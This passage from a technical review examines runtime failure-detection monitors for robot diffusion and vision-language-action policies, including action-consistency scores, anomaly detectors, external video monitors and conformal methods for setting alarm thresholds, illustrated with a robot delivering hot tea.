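The formula becomes very simple for an idealized version of the cup example. Let k be 1 for two paths on the same side of the jug and 0 for two paths on opposite sides. If a share p of the old batch and a share q of the new batch go left, then

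D = 2(p − q)²

| Share going left, old batch | Share going left, new batch | D |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 2 |

Unlike variance, this distance is zero when the split between two routes is stable. It is moderate when the policy commits to one route, which is harmless, and high when the policy completely reverses its choice. But if the shares stayed at 50/50, D would be zero even though successive draws could send the arm left, then right, then left again. In practice, each movement changes the observation and usually tips the shares toward one side.

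STAC adds up the distances over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold by running the policy in familiar conditions and taking the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful rollouts. Because the total never falls, this should limit false alarms at any point to about 5% of successful rollouts in similar conditions. Adding up the distances also helps detect slight but persistent jitter. Long failed rollouts have more chances to cross the threshold, but this doesn't fully explain STAC's results, since the total also grew faster in failed rollouts.

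Using too few samples can also inflate the total. In the cup example, chance differences between batches of 32 samples add an average of about 0.03 per call even when the 50/50 split doesn't change. Over 40 calls, this adds up to 1.25, more than the score for two genuine commitments. With 256 samples, the total over 40 calls is 0.16. Agia and colleagues used 256 samples on the two tasks where the policy's actions varied most and 32 on the other two.

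STAC can't detect a robot that stands still or confidently puts an object in the wrong place, so Sentinel adds a vision-language model, usually GPT-4o. The model receives a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It writes questions about the video, answers them, and then classifies the rollout as "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues queried it twice per rollout, and GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond. They argue that this delay is acceptable because progress failures are less urgent. That is true of a stalled arm, but an arm steadily carrying hot tea over someone's hands is urgent. The model might also classify that rollout as "ok" unless the task description mentioned the hands.

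They tested Sentinel on diffusion policies for four tasks. Three were simulated: Push-T, folding a box shut with two robots, and covering a box with a blanket. In the fourth, a real robot pushed a chair under a table. They provoked failures by using object sizes or positions beyond those in the demonstrations. On Push-T, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts without an alarm) above 90%. The table gives results for two of the other tasks.

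| Monitor | Box, detection rate | Box, false-alarm rate | Chair, detection rate | Chair, false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of sampled actions | 26% | 4% | 60% | 10% |
| Similarity to familiar camera images | 100% | 32% | – | – |
| Denoising error on the policy's own actions | 100% | 9% | – | – |
| STAC | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Sentinel (STAC and the model) | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

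STAC did far better than variance on the box task, though denoising error came close to STAC. On a separate set of rollouts, where most failures were progress failures, STAC detected only 44% of the failures. Adding the vision-language model raised the detection rate to 93% but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

The chair results come from just ten successful and ten failed rollouts. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Agia and colleagues say that their method detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them. Sentinel's average alarm on the chair task came 9.6 seconds into the rollout, but without knowing when the failures began, we can't tell whether that was early enough to help.

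Steady failures seem common enough to matter. In the four sets of VLA rollouts that Podolinsky and colleagues labeled, the robot was stuck or making no progress in 12–30% of failures. A stuck robot may still jitter, so STAC might detect some of these failures.

### Weaker results on VLAs

Agia and colleagues' policies had each learned a single task. STAC has done less well in 2026 comparisons on VLAs. In *FailureSpot* (2026), its AUROC ranged from 0.48, no better than guessing, to 0.84.

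The results are also mixed in a study by Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*. They ran STAC with 32 samples on recordings of two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, doing real tasks, with about 80 rollouts for each policy and task. They compared it with their own score, action chunk consistency (ACC), which needs only the chunk that the policy generates anyway. ACC takes the average gap between the old and new hand positions over the shared period. It divides the gap by how far the hand moves during that time, because a given mismatch matters more in slow, precise work. It then smooths the result:

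new score = 0.9 · previous score + 0.1 · latest gap

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score separates failures from successes. Perfect separation gives an area of 1, and random guessing gives an area about equal to the fraction of rollouts that fail.

| Task | X-VLA, STAC | X-VLA, ACC | π0.5, STAC | π0.5, ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
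| Drawer | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Cups | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

On a kitchen task with X-VLA, STAC scored 0.30 and ACC scored a perfect 1.00. STAC's best result was on Cups, the task whose demonstrations contain several strategies, where comparing whole distributions should help most. ACC matched that result using a single sample.

It isn't clear why STAC sometimes scored so low. The setting of β, which Agia and colleagues adapted to each task, may be one reason. If β is too small, any two different samples look unrelated and the distance hardly varies. Another possible reason is that extra samples add little when they all form one cluster, as Saied and colleagues found for two other VLAs. That could explain why ACC performs about as well as STAC, but not why STAC sometimes performs much worse.

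ACC is poor at detecting a single switch, however. Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score heavily because a policy may change its plan during a successful rollout, and only persistent changes suggest failure. A single switch from right to left therefore adds only a tenth of its size to the score. Even if the gap stayed large at every call, the score would take seven calls, or 2.8 seconds in the cup example, to reach half its eventual level. By then the cup could already be over the person's hands.

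### Switching between chunks

The policy samples new noise only when it generates a chunk, so accidental switches happen at the boundaries between chunks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an old chunk that takes the arm above an obstacle and a new one that takes it below. Jumping from one to the other jerks the arm, and averaging the two can send it toward the obstacle.

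One simple measure is how abruptly the actions change at each boundary. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, calculate it from three consecutive actions:

jₜ = ‖aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁‖

For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, the average was 0.195 at chunk boundaries and 0.094 elsewhere. The rough motion is therefore concentrated at the boundaries, but the policy may not have switched modes there, because two chunks can follow the same route and still leave a gap where they meet. A switch may also look smooth if the arm changes sides while it is still far from the jug, where the paths have barely separated.

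Cao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SegDiff*, use a more direct test. Their diffusion policy generates a path all the way to the next key pose, a point where the gripper opens or closes or the hand nearly stops. After the robot has executed the first part of the path, the program does the following:

1. It stores the rest of the path as a buffer, b.
2. It runs the diffusion sampler in reverse to find the noise that would produce b.
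3. It generates a continued path, c, from that noise and the new observation.
4. It generates a fresh path, f, from new random noise and the same observation.

The *buffer validity* is the root-mean-square difference between b and c. When it is large, the old plan no longer suits the scene. The *mode discrepancy* is the root-mean-square difference between f and c. When it is large, the fresh sample has left the old plan's mode. A value counts as large if it exceeds the biggest error that steps 2 and 3 produced on the training data, where the scene hadn't changed.

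| Old plan and continued path | Fresh path and continued path | Likely meaning | What the robot follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Close | The policy is keeping to its mode | A blend of the fresh path and the old plan |
| Close | Far apart | The fresh sample switched modes by chance | A blend of the continued path and the old plan |
| Far apart | Either | The scene has changed | The fresh path |

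This distinction would be useful in a monitor. If the arm is passing the jug on the right and a fresh sample goes left, the test shows whether the right-hand route is still open. The test doesn't identify the new mode, so the monitor would still have to classify the fresh path as left or right. A single fresh sample can also miss an alternative route, and would miss the left one half the time if half of all samples went left.

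Cao and colleagues tested the policy on a real task in which the robot could pick up a piece of cardboard from the left or the right. It succeeded in all ten attempts, compared with eight when it blended the old plan with fresh samples only. That difference could easily be luck. Their evidence is stronger on a task where a banana moved while the robot was reaching for it. The full rule succeeded in nine of ten attempts, using fresh samples succeeded in five, and always continuing the old plan succeeded in three.

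On the cardboard task, an ordinary diffusion policy sometimes dithered near its starting point but usually finished once it had committed to a side. It succeeded eight times out of ten, so switching isn't always a sign of failure. Cao and colleagues used mode discrepancy to control the robot and didn't report how often it correctly identified a switch.

### Holding the policy to one mode

Several methods are designed to prevent accidental switches. In *real-time chunking*, which Black and colleagues introduced, the policy generates its next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. The program fixes the actions that the robot will have executed by the time the new chunk is ready, and steers the rest of the new chunk toward the old plan with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 over the period the two chunks share. When only the first few actions were fixed, the policy sometimes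 still switched strategies after them.

Black and colleagues tested this on six real two-armed tasks with π0.5. The method worked as well with 200 milliseconds of added delay as without it, whereas averaging overlapping chunks made the robot shake so badly that its protective stop triggered. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) moves the extra computation into training, but the new chunk then takes into account only the fixed actions, not the rest of the old plan.

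*WarmPrior* changes the noise instead. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WarmPrior*, replace the usual noise, centered on zero, with noise centered on a guess at the next chunk:

w = μ + σ · (standard Gaussian noise)

The guess μ is either the chunk the robot just executed or the policy's earlier forecast of the next chunk. A small σ keeps the policy near its current mode, and a larger σ lets it reach others. In a toy task with two obstacles, an ordinary flow policy oscillated between passing above and below them. With WarmPrior, it kept to one path within each rollout but still varied its path between rollouts. The benefit was especially large when the policy drew new noise for every action. On one simulated task, this cut an ordinary policy's success rate from 23.3% to 1.3%, and WarmPrior recovered most of the loss.

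Zhan and colleagues' method, SEAM, gently pulls the first 20 actions of each new chunk toward the old plan. On LIBERO-10, it reduced the average jump between chunks by 27% without lowering success. Real-time chunking reduced the jump by 48%, but Zhan and colleagues show a rollout in which it kept the robot locked into a failed grasp.

These methods may weaken the monitors described above. STAC and ACC measure disagreement between successive chunks, which real-time chunking and SEAM are designed to remove. A failing policy could then look as consistent as a successful one, as plausibly happens with the robot locked into its failed grasp. This is an inference, because the experiments with real-time chunking, WarmPrior and SEAM measured success and smoothness, not failure detection. Some of the signal may remain, since the steering is only partial and a sudden change in the scene can still alter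 the plan. A developer who adds one of these methods should at least reset the alarm thresholds using new rollouts and check that the monitor still detects failures.

The monitor could also recover the missing signal by sampling an extra chunk without steering and comparing it with the steered one, much as SegDiff compares its fresh and continued paths. This should work with real-time chunking and SEAM, which leave the network unchanged. It is less promising with WarmPrior, whose network is trained to start mostly from informed guesses and may produce poor chunks from ordinary noise.

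Holding the policy to one route mostly helps a monitor that names the mode. If the arm rarely switches sides, the hidden Markov model can use a lower switching rate and reach higher confidence. Evidence from early in the turn also stays relevant for longer.

### The cost of sampling

Drawing extra chunks takes less computation than rerunning the whole policy, because the large vision-language backbone processes the observation only once. Black and colleagues measured π0.5 on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Generating one chunk took 76 milliseconds, and a method that draws 16 chunks and picks the most consistent took 115 milliseconds. Versions that also used a weaker second model for comparison took 169–223 milliseconds. Even the slowest would fit into the 400 milliseconds between calls in the cup example.

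Other setups leave less time for sampling. Seligmann and colleagues found the 32-sample methods too slow to run live with X-VLA, so they used recordings. Agia and colleagues, working with single-task diffusion policies, describe STAC's overhead as negligible. Cao and colleagues' test needs only two paths, so it added about 34 milliseconds to a control cycle of 622 milliseconds. A monitor could also save time by sampling heavily only near known decision points, such as the approach to the jug.

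Some policies always return the same chunk for the same observation, so repeated samples have zero spread whether the robot is right or wrong. Regression policies do this, and so do flow policies that start every call from the same noise, an option that Seligmann and colleagues suggest when a task doesn't need several modes. ACC still works on these policies because successive chunks can disagree where they overlap. *ActProbe* (2026) also takes one of its failure signals from the overlap between the last two chunks, and another from the latest chunk. But OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so its successive predictions don't overlap. *FailureSpot* suggests that this is why its detector, which relies partly on consistency between chunks, lost its lead on OpenVLA when judging whole rollouts.

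With a deterministic policy, a monitor could vary the observation instead of the noise. For example, it could shift the camera image by a few pixels and check whether the arm's next action chunk changes sides. Pan and colleagues suspect that policies switch sharply between behaviors as the scene changes, so a change of sides might mean that the arm is close to such a switch. This would need testing, because the shifted image might itself be unfamiliar enough to disturb the policy.

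## Detecting behavior outside the known modes

A monitor that names modes chooses from a list. If the list for the cup contains only left and right, and the arm lifts the cup over the jug, the monitor will still report left or right, possibly with high confidence.

### Why a classifier can't answer "none of these"

A typical classifier computes a number ℓ(z) for each mode and converts these numbers into probabilities:

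P(z | x) = exp(ℓ(z)) / Σ over z′ of exp(ℓ(z′))

The probabilities always add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between the modes' scores. If left scores 8 and right scores 6, the probability of left is 88%. It is still 88% if left scores −10 and right scores −12. Even if such low scores indicated that neither mode fits, the probabilities would not show it.

The hidden Markov model has the same weakness. Suppose an observation has a probability density of 10⁻⁹ under left and 10⁻¹² under right. If both modes were equally likely beforehand, the belief in left rises to 99.9%, even though the observation is extremely improbable under both. This is easy to detect from the denominator of the update, which measures how well all the modes together predicted the observation. A tiny denominator means that none of them fits. But this check requires a probability model of the observations in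 each mode, like von Hartz and colleagues' path models. A classifier such as q(z | s) doesn't provide one.

Adding a category called "other" helps only if the new behavior resembles the training examples of "other", and those examples would have to be varied. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), one policy for placing a square nut on a peg failed in six visibly different ways: the nut slipped out early or late, ended up tilted in one of three ways, or never left the table. The paper's method, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs and measures how far the current situation is from them. A monitor can combine such an *anomaly score* with a classifier, reporting "none of these" when the score is high and the classifier's label otherwise.

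### Three ways to measure unfamiliarity

Seligmann and colleagues use a distance. They run the VLA once over its fine-tuning data and record the activations just before the final layer. For each position in the action chunk, they compute the average activation vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the coordinates vary and which ones vary together. During a rollout, the score for an activation vector x is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

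d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With a single coordinate, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. When there are many coordinates, a deviation of a given size raises d more in directions where the training data varied little. The monitor uses the largest d² in the chunk.

One average can be a poor summary of several modes. Suppose a coordinate is near −1 when the arm goes left and near +1 when it goes right, and each route makes up half the data. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1, so both normal routes score about 1, while a value halfway between them scores 0. This halfway state would get the most normal score, though it never occurred in training and might mean that the arm is heading straight for the jug. Other coordinates may reveal the problem, but not necessarily. Measuring the distance to the nearest of many cluster centers avoids this flaw. Xu and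 colleagues tried this with 64 centers, and it did worse overall than the best learned scores.

*Random network distillation* uses two neural networks. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce g's output on familiar data. The score is their disagreement:

score(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖

On observations like those in training, f has learned the right output. On others, nothing has forced the two networks to agree.

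Xu and colleagues' preferred score, logpZO, uses a flow model. It works like a flow policy in reverse, turning an observation o into noise w. Training uses the points (1 − τ)o + τw and teaches the network the velocity w − o. At run time, the program starts from the observation and follows the learned velocity to an estimated noise vector, ŵ. Familiar observations should end up where Gaussian noise is common, and unfamiliar ones farther from zero, so the score is

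score(o) = ‖ŵ‖²

This isn't the true density of the observation, which would need an extra term that is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

Their detailed recipe takes a single step, ŵ = o + f(o, 0), where f is now the velocity network, and this changes what the score measures. At τ = 0, the input contains no information about the noise, so the network's best output is the average of w − o, which is −o. For a perfectly trained network, ŵ is then zero on familiar data. The one-step score therefore measures how far the network's output is from −o, which is closer to random network distillation than to a density, though it can still be a good measure of unfamiliarity.

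Seligmann and colleagues compared all three scores on the same activations, using their two VLAs and six real tasks. The table shows the average area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The last two rows add ACC, their chunk-consistency score, and VLA-FAIL, which raises an alarm when either ACC or the Mahalanobis distance is too high.

| Score | X-VLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 |
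| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Flow model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| ACC alone | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| VLA-FAIL (distance or ACC) | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The three anomaly scores performed almost equally well, but the choice of activations mattered much more. Seligmann and colleagues compute the activations from one fixed noise sample so that random sampling doesn't affect the score. When they used activations from ordinary sampling instead, random network distillation fell from 0.73 to 0.49 on π0.5. The Mahalanobis distance needs the least preparation time, at 70 minutes compared with 153 and 183 for the other two.

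Fixing the noise makes the score less useful for detecting modes. If one noise draw would send the arm left and another would send it right from the same observation, the score is the same for both. The score can detect an unfamiliar situation, but it can't detect an unusual choice until that choice changes what the cameras show.

VLA-FAIL uses the fine-tuning data and sets its thresholds from some successful rollouts, so it needs no failed ones. Seligmann and colleagues argue that the distance and ACC are reliable across tasks only when combined, because the distance catches endless retries and stock movements that don't suit the scene, while ACC catches jerky motion. On average, though, adding the distance to ACC did not improve the result with X-VLA and made it worse with π0.5. In simulation, the combination averaged slightly below ACC alone with both policies. The distance often gives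 an earlier alarm, which may justify some loss of accuracy.

FAIL-Detect was tested on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The score networks were trained on the demonstrations used to train the policy. Setting the thresholds took about 750–990 successful rollouts per simulated task with the flow policy, but at most 30 on the real robot. With the best score for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy a developer could expect, because a developer would have to pick one score in advance. The flow score performed most consistently and took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for STAC with 256 sampled chunks.

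### Requiring two warnings

A robot can encounter something new and cope with it. FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore also checks whether the policy seems to know what to do. It applies random network distillation to the policy's own encoding of the observation and measures the uncertainty of the sampled actions with entropy. For each future step in the chunk, it divides space into small cells and counts the share of samples, p, in each cell:

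H = −Σ p · log₂ p

It then sums H over the steps in the chunk. If all 32 sampled paths fall in one cell, the entropy at that step is 0 bits. If 16 fall in a cell left of the jug and 16 in a cell to the right, it is 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. If the samples spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. A clean split between two routes therefore scores much lower than samples scattered over many cells, which isn't always true with variance.

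FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent policy calls and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. High uncertainty alone isn't enough, because demonstrations vary and the policy learns some of that variation.

The developers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, using 50 successful rollouts per simulated task and 10 per real task for training and calibration. They also tried raising an alarm when *either* score was high. The thresholds were either constant or changed with elapsed rollout time. The last column shows alarm times as a share of the maximum rollout length.

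| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Changes with time | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score high | Changes with time | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Requiring both warnings clearly reduces false alarms, but FIPER's main version still interrupts about a third of successful rollouts. The developers also chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the test tasks, so FIPER might perform worse on a new task.

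The rule can miss unknown modes. If the arm is in an unfamiliar kitchen and every sampled path lifts the tea over the jug, the entropy is low and FIPER raises no alarm. The paper suggests the "either" rule when a failure could endanger people. That seems sensible with hot tea and hands on the table, but even the more cautious version of that rule interrupts more than half of the successful deliveries.

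### Unfamiliar doesn't mean wrong

An anomaly score can fail to distinguish three events: an unfamiliar scene that the policy handles well, a rare but valid strategy, and a familiar scene that the policy handles badly. Ideally, a monitor would raise a failure alarm only for the third, but the first two are more likely to produce a high score.

FIPER's simulated tests show how often a policy succeeds in an unfamiliar scene or fails in a familiar one. Some scenes were made unfamiliar by changing the size or position of objects, and the rest were left unchanged. We can use the success rates to calculate how a perfect scene-change detector, one that flagged every altered scene and nothing else, would have performed.

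| Task | Failed in unaltered scenes | Succeeded in altered scenes | Scene-change detector: detection rate | Scene-change detector: false-alarm rate | FIPER: detection rate | FIPER: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 11% | 57% | 92% | 66% | 75% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 36% | 83% | 64% | 84% | 38% |
| Push-T | 60% | 29% | 54% | 42% | 98% | 56% |

A perfect scene-change detector would be a poor failure detector. On Push-T, it would miss almost half of the failures because they happened in unaltered scenes. FIPER's balanced accuracy is higher on all three tasks, by 15 percentage points on Push-T, 14 on stacking and only 3 on sorting. FIPER therefore measures something more useful than whether someone altered the scene, although an unaltered scene can also become unfamiliar once the robot knocks something out of place.

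Xu and colleagues found the same problem on a real robot. The training data for cleaning up a spill contained white and gray towels, and they gave the robot a green one. The flow policy still succeeded in 76% of 50 rollouts. But when they set the thresholds using only familiar scenes, most scores did worse in the altered real-world scenes, and some flagged nearly every rollout as a failure. Recalibrating with successful rollouts from the altered scene was meant to fix this, but it requires knowing about the green towel in advance. Xu and colleagues add that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm, which may be true, although slow cleanups and failed ones are different events.

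There is less evidence about rare strategies because none of these studies labeled the strategy in each rollout. The closest evidence is FIPER's comparison of thresholds, in which those that changed over time raised more false alarms than those that didn't. FIPER attributes the extra false alarms partly to rollouts that did subtasks in a different order or at a different pace, so that a normal event happened at an unusual time. Some of the difference must also come from the time-varying thresholds being generally lower.

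Whether a rare strategy counts as unfamiliar also depends on the reference data. If the arm goes left in 2.4% of rollouts, there is a 30% chance that 50 calibration rollouts contain no left turn, and a 78% chance that 10 contain none. FIPER's novelty network, which learns from such rollouts, might then flag every left turn. VLA-FAIL compares activations with those from the demonstrations, where left may be as common as right, so the same turn could look normal. The developer has to decide whether "unknown" means something people never demonstrated or something the policy hasn't done before. FIPER's alarm would be useful if a person were sitting on the left, but only because the rare route would then happen to be the dangerous one.

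Failures in familiar scenes are the hardest for an anomaly score to catch. Seligmann and colleagues show failed rollouts in which the activations stayed close to the fine-tuning data. They also warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither the activations nor the successive chunks look unusual. For example, it could miss an arm that smoothly fetches the sugar bowl instead of the tea.

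A scene can also look familiar at first and turn out not to be. In one of FIPER's real-world tasks, a robot folded a rope into a pretzel. The experimenters sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The difference wasn't visible in the starting image and appeared only after the robot put down one end and the rope sprang back toward its old shape.

### Watching from outside

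A monitor can also be external, judging the camera images against the task without using the policy's internals. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, explains that internal monitors can detect a failure before it shows in the scene, but developers must refit them for each policy. External monitors work across policies but depend on what the cameras show. They can catch some failures that internal scores miss, such as a robot that has stopped halfway through the task. If they also receive the instruction, they may detect that the arm is holding the wrong object. Sentinel's vision-language model is an external monitor.

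*Robometer* (2026) presents the video monitor that Bhardwaj and colleagues compared with activation probes. The monitor is a reward model, which scores how well a robot is doing. It learned from expert, mediocre and failed rollouts, partly by comparing them. Its developers used its progress estimates to detect failures on a Franka arm in data unlike its training set. They labeled those rollouts as failures, successes or "suboptimal". The last label is useful for cases such as a delivery that arrives but spills a little.

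*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes an external monitor that tracks the current phase of the task. At each evaluation, it uses the instruction and the last eight sets of camera images to choose one of seven phases, such as "pick", "transport" or "insert", and to estimate separate probabilities of failure and completion. Before learning these labels, its image encoder trained on 25 hours of unlabeled robot recordings, partly by predicting what the cameras would show next.

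The monitor was tested on 66 rollouts of four tasks, including deliberate errors and failed attempts. Average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve, measures how well the monitor separates failing moments from normal ones.

| Monitor | Labeled training rollouts | Phase accuracy | Failure detection, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 52 | 93.1% | 45.9% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 52 | 88.8% | 59.4% |
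| RoboMonitor | 100 | 93.6% | 72.0% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 100 | 91.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2, shown a few examples | – | 74.7% | 32.5% |

With 52 labeled rollouts, RoboMonitor was good at identifying the phase but poor at detecting failures. Doubling the number of labeled rollouts hardly changed its phase accuracy but greatly improved its failure detection. This makes sense because every rollout contains the normal phases, while failures are rarer and more varied.

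Ajith and colleagues also used RoboMonitor to trigger prepared recovery movements. A real two-armed robot packing reels failed in 18 of 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of these failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those. In 40 simulated trials, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11. Neither set had any false triggers, but with only 40 trials in each, the true rate could still be as high as about 7% of trials. These are strong results for tasks that were in the training data.

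RoboMonitor doesn't solve the unknown-mode problem, however. Its phase output must be one of the seven, so it would probably label an arm lifting the tea over the jug as "transport". The separate failure output was trained on labeled failures and may not respond to a new kind of failure. An external monitor could use an anomaly score instead. *ReAP* (2026) describes one called RC-NF, which uses a flow model to estimate whether objects are moving normally given the robot's state.

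The delay has two parts: computing time and the time it takes for a mistake to become visible. RoboMonitor takes 180–200 milliseconds to process each set of images, so a hand moving at 20 centimeters per second travels about 4 centimeters before the result is ready. It would travel 11 centimeters in the 550 milliseconds that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for Robometer. Faster hardware can't shorten the second part. Ajith and colleagues report their computing time but not how long after each failure the alarm came. A second or two may not matter if the robot drops a reel, but it would if tea is already tilting over someone's hands.

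### Turning the unknown into a known mode

In November 2026, the Technical University of Munich announced a robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for help. Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig, who also worked on FIPER, led the research. According to *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a press release on the German science news service idw, the robot runs on a VLA that assesses whether it can do its task. If it can't, a person guides the robot through the movement, and the researchers use the new data for further training. Concentrating on uncertain situations reduced the amount of training by up to 20%.

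The system stores what it learns about each new skill in an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, and selects the adapter for the current task. This keeps new training from overwriting old skills. The choice of adapter might also help with mode detection, because it shows which skill the system has selected, though not whether the arm is performing it correctly.

The main addition to FIPER is that an unfamiliar situation becomes training data after the alarm, so the robot may be able to handle it next time. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it doesn't show that the robot recognizes its limits more reliably than the earlier monitors do. The 20% saving applies to training rather than safety. As with other fine-tuning, the developer would have to update the monitor after each round. Otherwise, if people taught the arm to lift the tea over the jug, the monitor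 could keep stopping it because the anomaly score would still be based on the old data.

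## Setting alarm thresholds and interpreting an alarm

Each of these monitors produces a score, and the arm stops when the score crosses a chosen threshold. A few dozen successful rollouts are enough to set a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. Interpreting an alarm also requires knowing how often the policy fails and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### A threshold from successful rollouts

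Suppose a developer records n successful deliveries of tea and notes the highest score in each. *Conformal prediction* turns these n values into a threshold. The developer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, sorts the values, and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Let M be the highest score in the next successful delivery. The method assumes that this delivery is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that the n + 1 deliveries could equally well have come in any order. M is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It exceeds q only if its rank is above k, so

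P(M > q) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 50 deliveries and a 5% target, k is 49. The threshold is therefore the second-highest of the 50 values, and the next successful delivery has a 2 in 51 chance (3.9%) of causing a false alarm. With fewer than 19 deliveries, k is larger than the number of deliveries, so no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successful calibration rollouts per run on their real robot, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 7%.

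This limit applies to whole rollouts, so it is much stricter than the threshold Mahato and Ren used, which 5% of individual steps exceeded. But it holds on average over new rollouts and over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 50 calibration rollouts, the resulting threshold has a 28% chance of an actual false-alarm rate above 5%, and a 3% chance of a rate above 10%.

The false-alarm limit is also an average over modes. If the arm goes left in 2.4% of successful deliveries, the monitor could raise a false alarm on every one of them and still meet a 5% target. A developer who wants the limit to hold for each route has to calibrate each route separately, and collecting 19 successful left-hand deliveries would take about 800 deliveries. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect failures, since a threshold so high that the alarm never sounds would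 meet it.

The argument holds only if the developer fixed the scoring method without using the calibration data. *OGAM* (2026), which monitors a VLA's attention to objects, states this condition and calls its own 5% target nominal. *SAFE* tuned its detector on the same rollouts it used for calibration, so its limit isn't strictly guaranteed even on familiar tasks.

### A threshold that changes over time

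A constant threshold works badly for a score that normally rises, such as *SAFE*'s running total. Suppose the total usually reaches 2 after 5 seconds and 8 after 20 seconds. The threshold has to be above 8, so a total of 6 after 5 seconds sets off no alarm, though it is three times the usual value. *Functional conformal prediction*, which both *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues use, makes the threshold follow the typical score:

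1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into two groups, A and B.
2. Use group A to compute the average score μₜ at each time step, and a width wₜ that is larger at times when the scores vary more.
3. For each rollout in group B, find its largest relative excess over the average, D = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ) / wₜ.
4. Sort the values of D and choose h from them, using the same rule as for q.
5. Raise an alarm when the score sₜ exceeds μₜ + h · wₜ.

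Xu and colleagues print the difference in step 3 with the opposite sign, which would calibrate a lower limit instead of an upper one. Each rollout in group B contributes one number, so the ranking argument still holds. At most a fraction α of successful rollouts should ever cross the moving threshold.

FIPER's extra false alarms suggest that a moving threshold works best when rollouts follow a similar schedule. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a change in conditions can alter the robot's speed.

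### Limiting false alarms and missed failures together

Neither kind of conformal threshold limits missed failures. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can. It assumes that each candidate threshold violates the targets and accepts one only if the calibration data provide strong evidence otherwise.

Podolinsky and colleagues applied this to VLA-TuG, their failure probe, with two targets: a false-alarm rate of at most α and an early detection rate of at least β. For each threshold it tests, the program does the following:

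1. It counts the successful calibration rollouts with an alarm, and computes the chance of a count that low if the true false-alarm rate were α.
2. It counts the failed rollouts without an alarm at or before failure onset, and computes the chance of a count that low if the true miss rate were 1 − β.
3. It accepts the threshold if both chances are small enough.

Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this by testing thresholds in a preset order and stopping at the first one that fails. Here, low thresholds cause too many false alarms and high ones miss too many failures, so any acceptable thresholds lie in the middle. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore started from 40 points along a list of 181 thresholds. They divided the 10% overall chance of error they allowed by 40, so both chances must be at most 0.25%.

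With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold meets both targets on rollouts like those used for calibration. The program uses the accepted threshold with the highest early detection rate in the calibration data. If it accepts none, it returns no threshold.

Suppose the calibration set has 80 successes and 100 failures, which is typical of Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated runs, and the targets are 20% false alarms and 35% early detection. A threshold passes only if it raises at most 6 false alarms (7.5%) and catches at least 50 failures early (50%), so the calibration results have to be much better than the targets. With only 14 successes, the program couldn't certify a false-alarm target below 35% even if none of them set off an alarm. The researchers left the real robot out of this experiment because it had too few calibration rollouts.

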